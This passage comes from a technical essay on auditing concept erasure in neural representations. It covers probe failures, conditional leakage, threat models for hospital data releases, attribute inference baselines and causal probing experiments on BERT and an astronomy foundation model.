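KRaM, a nonlinear eraser, left less conditional leakage but hurt task performance more. When Pont and Garth applied their method before LEACE, conditional leakage fell to 10.2% on Jigsaw but stayed at 95.8% for surgeons and nurses. They rightly present the method as a way to preserve task accuracy at a given level of overall linear leakage, and don't claim that it removes the concept completely.

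### Why probes use features other than the concept's own

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove that a probe can use task features even when the concept's own features are good enough. They assume the easiest case, where the concept features and task features occupy separate coordinates and a linear probe can predict C perfectly from the concept features alone.

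Their proof concerns maximum-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if trained long enough. If the task features also separate the examples nearest the boundary, using them increases the margin, so the trained probe gives them some weight.

Four examples are enough to show this:

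| C | Concept feature | Task feature | Distance from boundary using the concept feature | Distance from boundary using both | What remains after removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 0 | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 | −2.83 |

The task feature does not predict C across the four examples, because each of its values occurs once in each class. But it matches C for the two examples closest to the boundary. The maximum-margin probe gives both features equal weight because this increases the smallest distance between an example and the boundary from 1 to 1.41.

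An eraser that removes the probe's direction will remove some task information and leave some concept information. The last column shows the result of one step of INLP. The first and third examples are now identical, so neither label can be read from them, but the other two examples still reveal both labels. A second step would remove the only remaining dimension, leaving no information at all. LEACE uses class means instead of a trained probe, and in this example it would leave only the task feature.

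To test whether this happens in practice, Kumar and colleagues trained task classifiers that didn't use the concept, by training them on data in which the concept had a single value. They then ran INLP on data in which the task and concept labels agreed for a share κ of the examples, with κ from 0.5 to 0.99. Erasing the concept should not have changed these classifiers' accuracy. On a synthetic dataset, however, it eventually fell to 50% at every κ, and it fell faster when κ was higher. On MultiNLI, where the task was to detect contradictions and the concept was the presence of negation words, accuracy fell to chance at every κ above 0.5.

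Stopping INLP early could make a classifier depend on the concept for the first time. In the synthetic data at κ = 0.8, task accuracy began to fall after about seven steps. By then, changing the concept in a sentence moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. These results show that erasing a concept can lower task accuracy even when the model did not rely on the concept before erasure, although researchers sometimes treat such a fall as evidence that it did.

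They also tested adversarial erasure. On MultiNLI, the concept probe's accuracy stopped falling at a level above 50% that rose with κ. One would expect this even if erasure had perfectly removed the concept's own features, because the task features alone predict the concept with accuracy κ. For accuracy on balanced labels, κ therefore plays the same role as the imputation ceiling does for AUROC. A probe that scores κ may be using only the task features or what remains of the concept.

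### The spuriousness score

To tell whether a classifier relies on the concept, Kumar and colleagues propose testing it where the usual association breaks down. If contradictions usually contain negation words, the minority examples are contradictions without such words and other sentence pairs that contain them. The spuriousness score is

|1 − A/A*|

where A is the classifier's accuracy on the minority examples, and A* is the accuracy there of a clean classifier that doesn't use the concept. If the clean classifier is right 80% of the time and the tested one 60%, the score is 0.25. For three of their four datasets, adversarial training didn't reduce this score significantly compared with ordinary training.

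Like an error gap between groups, this score depends on what a task classifier uses, so a score of zero doesn't show that the concept was erased. The score is more useful in an audit with the two labels swapped. It then compares a concept probe's accuracy on the minority examples with that of a probe trained within a single task label. A large gap suggests that the concept probe gets much of its overall accuracy from task features, in which case the auditor should measure conditional leakage with the probe trained within a task label.

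### When the task label never varies within a person

Conditional measures need examples that share a task label but differ in concept value, and sometimes also examples that share a concept value but differ in task label. Lin and colleagues describe a case where examples of the second kind don't exist. One of the EEG datasets from which they erased personal identity has one recording from each of 65 people, 36 with Alzheimer's disease and 29 without.

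Here the concept is identity and the task is to detect the disease. LEACE gives all 65 people the same mean. Each diagnosis group's mean is a weighted average of its members' means, so the two groups also have equal means. Erasing identity therefore removes all linear information about the diagnosis on the fitting data, regardless of how the disease affects the brain.

The result was different for mental arithmetic, because every person in that dataset was recorded both at rest and while calculating. The two states differ within each person, so LEACE can equalise the person means without removing that difference. Balanced accuracy at telling the states apart rose by 6 to 12 percentage points after erasure, depending on the EEG model.

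Erasing identity separately within each diagnosis would keep the difference between the two groups, but it wouldn't show that the disease caused it. The groups contain different people, so their means would differ even if Alzheimer's had no effect on EEG. With 65 person means in 200 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups formed from these people.

Testing on new people helps. A linear classifier using one of the models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81 on people absent from its training data. But Lin and colleagues point out that such a score may still reflect stable personal traits that happen to correlate with the diagnosis in this sample. Recording each person more often doesn't solve this problem for a lasting condition. They conclude that researchers need separate physiological evidence that the features reflect the disease.

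### Whether a surviving proxy counts as leakage

Suppose an eraser removes all information about chest tubes except what the diagnosis implies. The erased image X' still shows whether a lung has collapsed. Since 39% of images with a collapsed lung show a tube, compared with about 1% of the others, X' still helps predict whether a tube was present. Whether the erasure succeeded depends on whether the custodian promised to prevent such predictions.

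One can reasonably call this leakage. An insurer who wants to know about past treatment doesn't care whether a prediction comes from the tube or from the lung, and the patient might not either. If the hospital promised that nobody could infer from the release who had a tube, the promise is false. The objection is stronger when the recipients don't already have the diagnosis, because they can then get it from X' and use it to infer the tube.

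He and colleagues take the opposite view. The hospital authorised recipients to learn the diagnosis, and anyone who knows it can make this inference without seeing X'. They compare this with differential privacy, a formal standard that also permits conclusions about a person that follow from population statistics. Counting imputation as leakage would also penalise every useful release, and an eraser could improve its score just by making the diagnosis harder to read. Kumar and colleagues reach a similar position with a different argument. They want to remove features that would change if the concept changed, and keep task features that are merely correlated with it.

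For a release with an authorised task, the second view measures an eraser better because it counts only information that the eraser could remove without harming the task. But the result depends on how finely the auditor records the task label, W. For example, doctors may be more likely to insert a tube when a lung has collapsed badly. If W records only whether the lung has collapsed, the information that severity gives about the tube counts as conditional leakage, even though severity is a legitimate medical feature of the condition. If W includes severity, the same information counts as imputation. A custodian could therefore make the measured leakage disappear by defining the task more broadly, without removing any information, and should fix the definition before the audit.

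Outside privacy, the first view is sometimes right. An employer may want a hiring score to have the same average for men and women overall, accepting that this will make the score less accurate if qualifications differ between the groups. Another employer may want the score to have the same average for men and women at each level of qualification. The proof above shows that a useful linear score can't meet both goals when qualification and gender are associated.

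A privacy auditor should therefore report the imputation ceiling alongside the conditional AUROC. If the ceiling is too high, better erasure won't help, because anyone who can reliably read the diagnosis from the released data can also guess tubes that well. The hospital would then have to restrict who receives the data or not release it for that task.

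## Who the audit is meant to protect against

A hospital that restricts who receives its data also changes what the audit has to show. A research partner with a signed contract is less of a threat than a stranger who downloads a public file and keeps it for twenty years. The reader of X' could also be a classifier that the hospital has already installed, or the later layers of the network that computed X. A probe that scores at chance is evidence about only one kind of reader, so before choosing a probe, auditors should decide which reader must be unable to recover the concept. Security researchers call a written description of that reader a threat model.

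### Five properties of a reader

| Property | Range | How the audit changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model class | From one linear classifier to anything an attacker can train | Use a linear probe for the first, several nonlinear families for the second |
| Labelled examples | From none to every case in a hospital network | Train probes on at least as many labels as the reader could get |
| Side information | From nothing to the task label and other facts about each person | Give it to the probe, and compare with a probe that has only the side information |
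| Raw representations or the eraser | From neither to both | Add any labelled data the reader could erase themselves, and try to undo the eraser |
| Other layers or releases | From X' alone to later layers or other versions of the same data | Probe the versions together, or probe every later layer |

The fourth property matters because many representations come from public models. Someone who has both the model and the eraser can compute X' for X-rays in their own archive, where they already know who had a chest tube, so they can produce labelled examples without using the release. Without the eraser, they need to know C for some of the patients in the release.

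Other releases of the same data can undo an erasure completely. Suppose X has two uncorrelated coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and only x₁ reveals the tube. The hospital's first release removes x₁ and leaves x₂. A year later the hospital refits the eraser to more patients, gets a slightly different direction, and publishes the same patients' data again, leaving x₂ − 0.1x₁. Anyone with both releases can subtract the second from the first to get 0.1x₁, then multiply by ten to recover the erased coordinate.

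The same thing happens with LEACE in 768 dimensions. Each release lacks one direction, and if the two directions differ, each release supplies what the other lacks. Apart from rounding error, a linear probe that receives both vectors for each patient can do as well as one that receives X. The hospital should either keep using the first eraser for those patients or audit the two vectors joined together. It faces the same problem if one release erases chest tubes and another erases sex.

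### A shared dataset of representations

He et al. describe three parties to a data release. The custodian has the raw data and both sets of labels, and wants X' to support the task while revealing as little as possible about C beyond what W reveals. An honest recipient gets X' and W for some examples and trains a model to predict W. The attacker has X', knows C for some of the people in the release, and tries to infer it for the others. As in the chest X-ray study, the attacker could be one of the recipients.

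This attacker can train any model and doesn't need the eraser, because the known patients provide labelled examples of X'. He and colleagues also give the attacker the true task label when they measure conditional leakage, even if the release wouldn't include it. No release protocol gives an attacker more than that, so this choice doesn't understate the leak. For a shared dataset, the audit therefore needs nonlinear probes that receive W and are trained on people outside the eraser's fitting data.

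The probe's score then needs a baseline. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compares two kinds of attackers who try to infer a missing fact about a person. Both know most of the other facts, but only one kind has access to a trained model. Two attacks from earlier papers each did worse in three of four tests than always guessing the most common value. The best attack that could only query the model was about as accurate as imputation without it. An attacker can therefore guess an attribute well even when the model adds nothing.

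Jayaraman and Evans don't conclude that imputation is harmless, because an attacker may not know how the known facts relate to the missing one and can learn this from the model. With a two-valued diagnosis, the attacker has little to learn, since any doctor knows that chest tubes go with collapsed lungs. With twenty background facts, an attacker might need thousands of records to impute well. An auditor should therefore compare two attackers who have the same records, only one of whom also has the release.

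Some custodians would like to make a stronger promise, that the representation reveals nothing except what the task requires. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) formalise this promise in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* and prove that it conflicts with usefulness. They call whatever the task label W reveals "fundamental leakage", and measure how many times as often an attacker guesses an attribute correctly with both the representation X' and W as with W alone. Their theorem assumes that every input could have received any task label, as can happen when labels contain mistakes. Under that assumption, if predicting W from X' is right u times as often as always guessing the most common label, then for some attribute, adding X' to W also multiplies the attacker's success rate by at least u, whatever method produced X'.

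For example, suppose half of all patients have a collapsed lung, X' identifies them perfectly, and the recorded diagnosis W is wrong for a random 10% of patients. X' predicts W with 90% accuracy, which is 1.8 times the 50% from guessing. Suppose also that an attribute equals 0 if the diagnosis is wrong and otherwise equals the patient's ward number, from 1 to 9, with patients spread randomly over the wards. Given W alone, all ten values are equally likely, so a guess is right 10% of the time. Someone who also has X' can spot every wrong diagnosis and has a one in nine chance with each remaining patient, so they are right 20% of the time, twice as often as with W alone.

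Few hospitals would worry about that attribute. The theorem rules out a promise covering every attribute, but a custodian can still protect one named attribute, such as chest tubes. If the input fully determines W, the custodian can even keep the broader promise by releasing only W. That promise may still not be enough, because fundamental leakage can itself lead to harmful inferences, as Stadler and colleagues point out.

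### A fixed linear classifier

Suppose instead that the hospital never releases X'. It uses X' only as the input to an installed linear classifier that gives each patient a risk score, and it wants men and women to have the same average score. Linear guardedness guarantees this, so a linear audit on new patients is enough. Whether a neural network could predict gender from X' doesn't matter as long as nobody can run one on it.

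An auditor who knows the classifier also needs fewer labels, because they can skip the probe and compare the two groups' average scores directly. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, about 3,100 labels in two equal groups give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1. If that were the only difference between the groups in 768 dimensions, a simple linear probe trained on 3,100 labels would be right only about 50.2% of the time, because it would first have to find the direction.

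Several ordinary changes to the system would make this audit insufficient:

- The hospital turns scores into decisions with a threshold. The auditor should then compare how often each group gets each decision.
- The classifier chooses among three or more classes. Its choices can then reveal the concept, as Ravfogel and colleagues showed.
- The hospital fits separate weights for each ward. The system is then no longer linear overall, and the groups' average scores can differ within a ward.
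- Another department trains its own model on the stored representations. The reader is now whatever that department builds.

### Experiments on what a model uses

Researchers also erase a concept inside a network to test whether the network relies on it. In this case, the rest of the network takes the place of the privacy attacker, but its weights are fixed, so a newly trained probe may find information that the network has never learned to use.

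In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) judge edits with probes that they trained on unedited representations and did not retrain. They studied how BERT chooses between "locks" and "lock" in sentences like "The boy with the keys ___ the door". They aimed to edit whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural while preserving the number of the noun just before the gap ("keys").

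Completeness measures how close the probe's output comes to the goal of the edit. When the goal is to erase the subject's number, the probe should give singular and plural equal probability. If it gives singular the probability p, completeness is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|. When the goal is to change singular to plural, completeness is the probability the probe gives to plural. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the probe's probabilities for the other noun, as a share of the largest possible change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low for an edit that does nothing, even though such an edit has perfect selectivity.

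The table gives results for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, changes the number | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, changes the number | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Linear, erases the number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, erases the number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

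After INLP, the probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average. Nonlinear methods that change the number were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The two erasers came last in nearly every layer.

AlterRep and INLP use the same linear classifiers, so the gap between them comes from the kind of edit. Canby and colleagues suggest that the kind of edit matters because changing "boy" to "boys" gives a real sentence, whereas no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. Erased vectors are therefore unlike any the probe was trained on.

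This makes completeness a poor measure of leakage. If an eraser replaced every vector with the same constant, no information would remain. But a fixed probe might still assign that constant a 90% probability of being singular, which would make completeness only 0.2. Conversely, an edit could move the subject's number into coordinates the probe doesn't use, and completeness could then be 1 even though a retrained probe would recover the number every time.

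For an experiment on what BERT uses, it matters more whether the fixed probe responds to the edit as BERT does. There is some evidence that it does. More reliable edits generally did more damage to BERT's choice of verb, and most settings of AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. The four methods it compares don't include INLP or RLACE, so it doesn't show whether those erasers would do as badly on these models.

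### When the next layer can read the concept again

Even when a retrained probe finds no information about an erased concept, the rest of the network may still have it. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The paper examines AION-1, a model that can estimate a galaxy's redshift (the stretching of its light, which indicates distance) from its image and overall brightness. The study tested whether the model uses the galaxy's spatial extent, or how far its light spreads across the sky.

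AION-1 represents each galaxy as 585 vectors called tokens, most of which describe patches of the image. The tokens pass through twelve blocks, and each block starts with attention, which mixes information between tokens. Zhang and colleagues averaged each galaxy's tokens after block 1 and fitted the LEACE eraser to these averages for about 54,000 galaxies. They applied the eraser to every token and ran the remaining blocks normally.

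They scored linear probes by R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a probe predicts, which is 0 for a constant guess. The probes were retrained for each stage and tested on other galaxies:

| Where the probe reads | Spatial extent, no erasure | Spatial extent, after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Average token after block 1 | 0.903 | 0.000 |
| Average token after block 2's attention | 0.912 | 0.909 |
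| Average token at the end | 0.936 | 0.913 |

Both results after erasure can be true because the guarantee covers only linear predictors that use the average token, whereas attention takes the individual tokens and combines them nonlinearly. Suppose each galaxy has two tokens, each a single number, with values 3 and −3 for a compact galaxy and 1 and −1 for an extended one. The average is zero for both kinds, so a probe on the average can't distinguish them. But if attention weights each token t in proportion to eᵗ, its output is 2.99 for the compact galaxy and 0.76 for the extended one, and a linear probe on that output can tell them apart.

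Everything after block 1 received only erased tokens, so the information must have survived in them. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the model rebuilds the representation it lost or forms a different one. Either way, the replacement is incomplete, because the R² of a linear probe for redshift at the end of the model fell from 0.918 to 0.865. An eraser fitted to shuffled labels reduced it only to 0.908.

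A researcher who saw only this modest drop might underestimate how much AION-1 uses spatial extent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each galaxy's image with a compact blob of the same brightness, the R² of the model's redshift predictions fell from 0.931 to 0.556, which suggests that the model makes substantial use of spatial extent. Disabling a single component can be just as misleading. When they disabled the part of block 1's attention from which spatial extent was easiest to read, the predictions hardly changed, because the other parts also carried the information.

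An auditor who wants to know what concept information the rest of a network can use should therefore probe every later layer as well as the one with the eraser. Concept scrubbing is one way to stop later layers from recovering the concept.

### Leakage against the number of labels

Unlike the rest of a network, an attacker can keep collecting labels, and an erasure that holds against 100 may fail against 100,000. The formula used earlier for a simple linear probe shows how much this can matter. Release A has 768 numbers per person, and its two class means each lie 0.25 standard deviations from their midpoint. Release B has only ten numbers, and its class means lie 0.15 from theirs. The concept is balanced, and the table gives the probe's approximate accuracy:

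| Attacker's labels | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 56.7% | 55.8% |
| 100,000 | 59.3% | 55.9% |

An auditor who tested with only 1,000 labels would choose release A, which is the worse choice against an attacker with 100,000 labels. B's leak is smaller but easier to find, so its curve levels off early, while A's curve is still rising at 10,000 labels.

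The attacker's budget also affects how much a release adds to what they could work out anyway. Jayaraman and Evans gave attackers different numbers of records from the population and asked them to pick out Hispanic people in a dataset called Texas-100X. The table shows what share of each attacker's 100 most confident picks were correct:

| Attacker | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
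| No access to the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Can query the model | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Can inspect the model's neurons | 64% | 51% | 50% |

Inspecting the model's neurons doubled the success rate when the attacker had 50 records, but access to the model made no clear difference with 5,000. These attacks target trained models rather than erased representations, but they show that an attacker's total success can rise with more records while the benefit of access shrinks. An audit of a shared dataset should therefore plot one curve for a probe given X' and the side information, and another for a probe given the side information alone.

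To draw the curves, the auditor can train probes on 100 labels, then 300, 1,000 and so on up to the full set, scoring every probe on the same test people. Small training sets need several random draws because results vary a lot between them. The auditor should also choose the probe's settings separately at each size, since a penalty that suits 100 labels may make the probe miss a leak at 10,000. If the curve is still rising at the last point, the auditor can conclude little about an attacker with more labels.

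### Whether to assume the strongest reader every time

A custodian who tailors the audit can easily underestimate attackers, or choose a weak one to get a passing result. One could therefore argue that auditors should always assume the strongest possible attacker. Stadler and colleagues do so in their theory, where the attacker makes the best guess that the available information allows. They describe this assumption as standard practice in security and privacy.

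Auditing against an attacker with unlimited knowledge has drawbacks, though. Samples alone can't put a useful upper limit on what such an attacker would learn. Nearly every eraser in use, including LEACE, would fail the audit, so it would no longer distinguish a careful erasure from a useless one. A custodian who insisted on passing might have to add so much noise that X' became worthless for the task.

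The rule gives wrong answers for the other two purposes. The hospital would reject a linear classifier with equal average scores because a neural network that nobody can run could recover the concept. A researcher would discard an edit that stops the rest of the network from recovering the concept, because a new probe could still recover it.

The case for the rule is much stronger when a release can't be recalled. A hospital can switch off an installed classifier when someone finds a leak, but it can't retrieve copies of a public dataset. Chest-tube records may stay sensitive for decades, and in that time attackers will get better models, more labels and other datasets about the same people. Today's typical attacker is therefore too weak a standard for auditing a release that can't be recalled.

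For a public release, the custodian should build the strongest attacker it can. This attacker should have several nonlinear probe families, the true task label, the eraser itself and every concept label the hospital can spare, even if no outsider has that many today. If it exceeds the agreed margin, the hospital shouldn't publish. Even if it stays below the margin, a better attacker may appear later, and the hospital has to decide whether it can accept that risk.

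When nonlinear attackers are a concern, He and colleagues recommend either a nonlinear eraser aimed at conditional leakage or controls outside the representation, such as access restrictions and data use agreements. A hospital could also keep X' on its own computers and let recipients train their models there. The hospital could then cut off access later, but it would still need to check the models that recipients take away, since a trained model can reveal attributes too.
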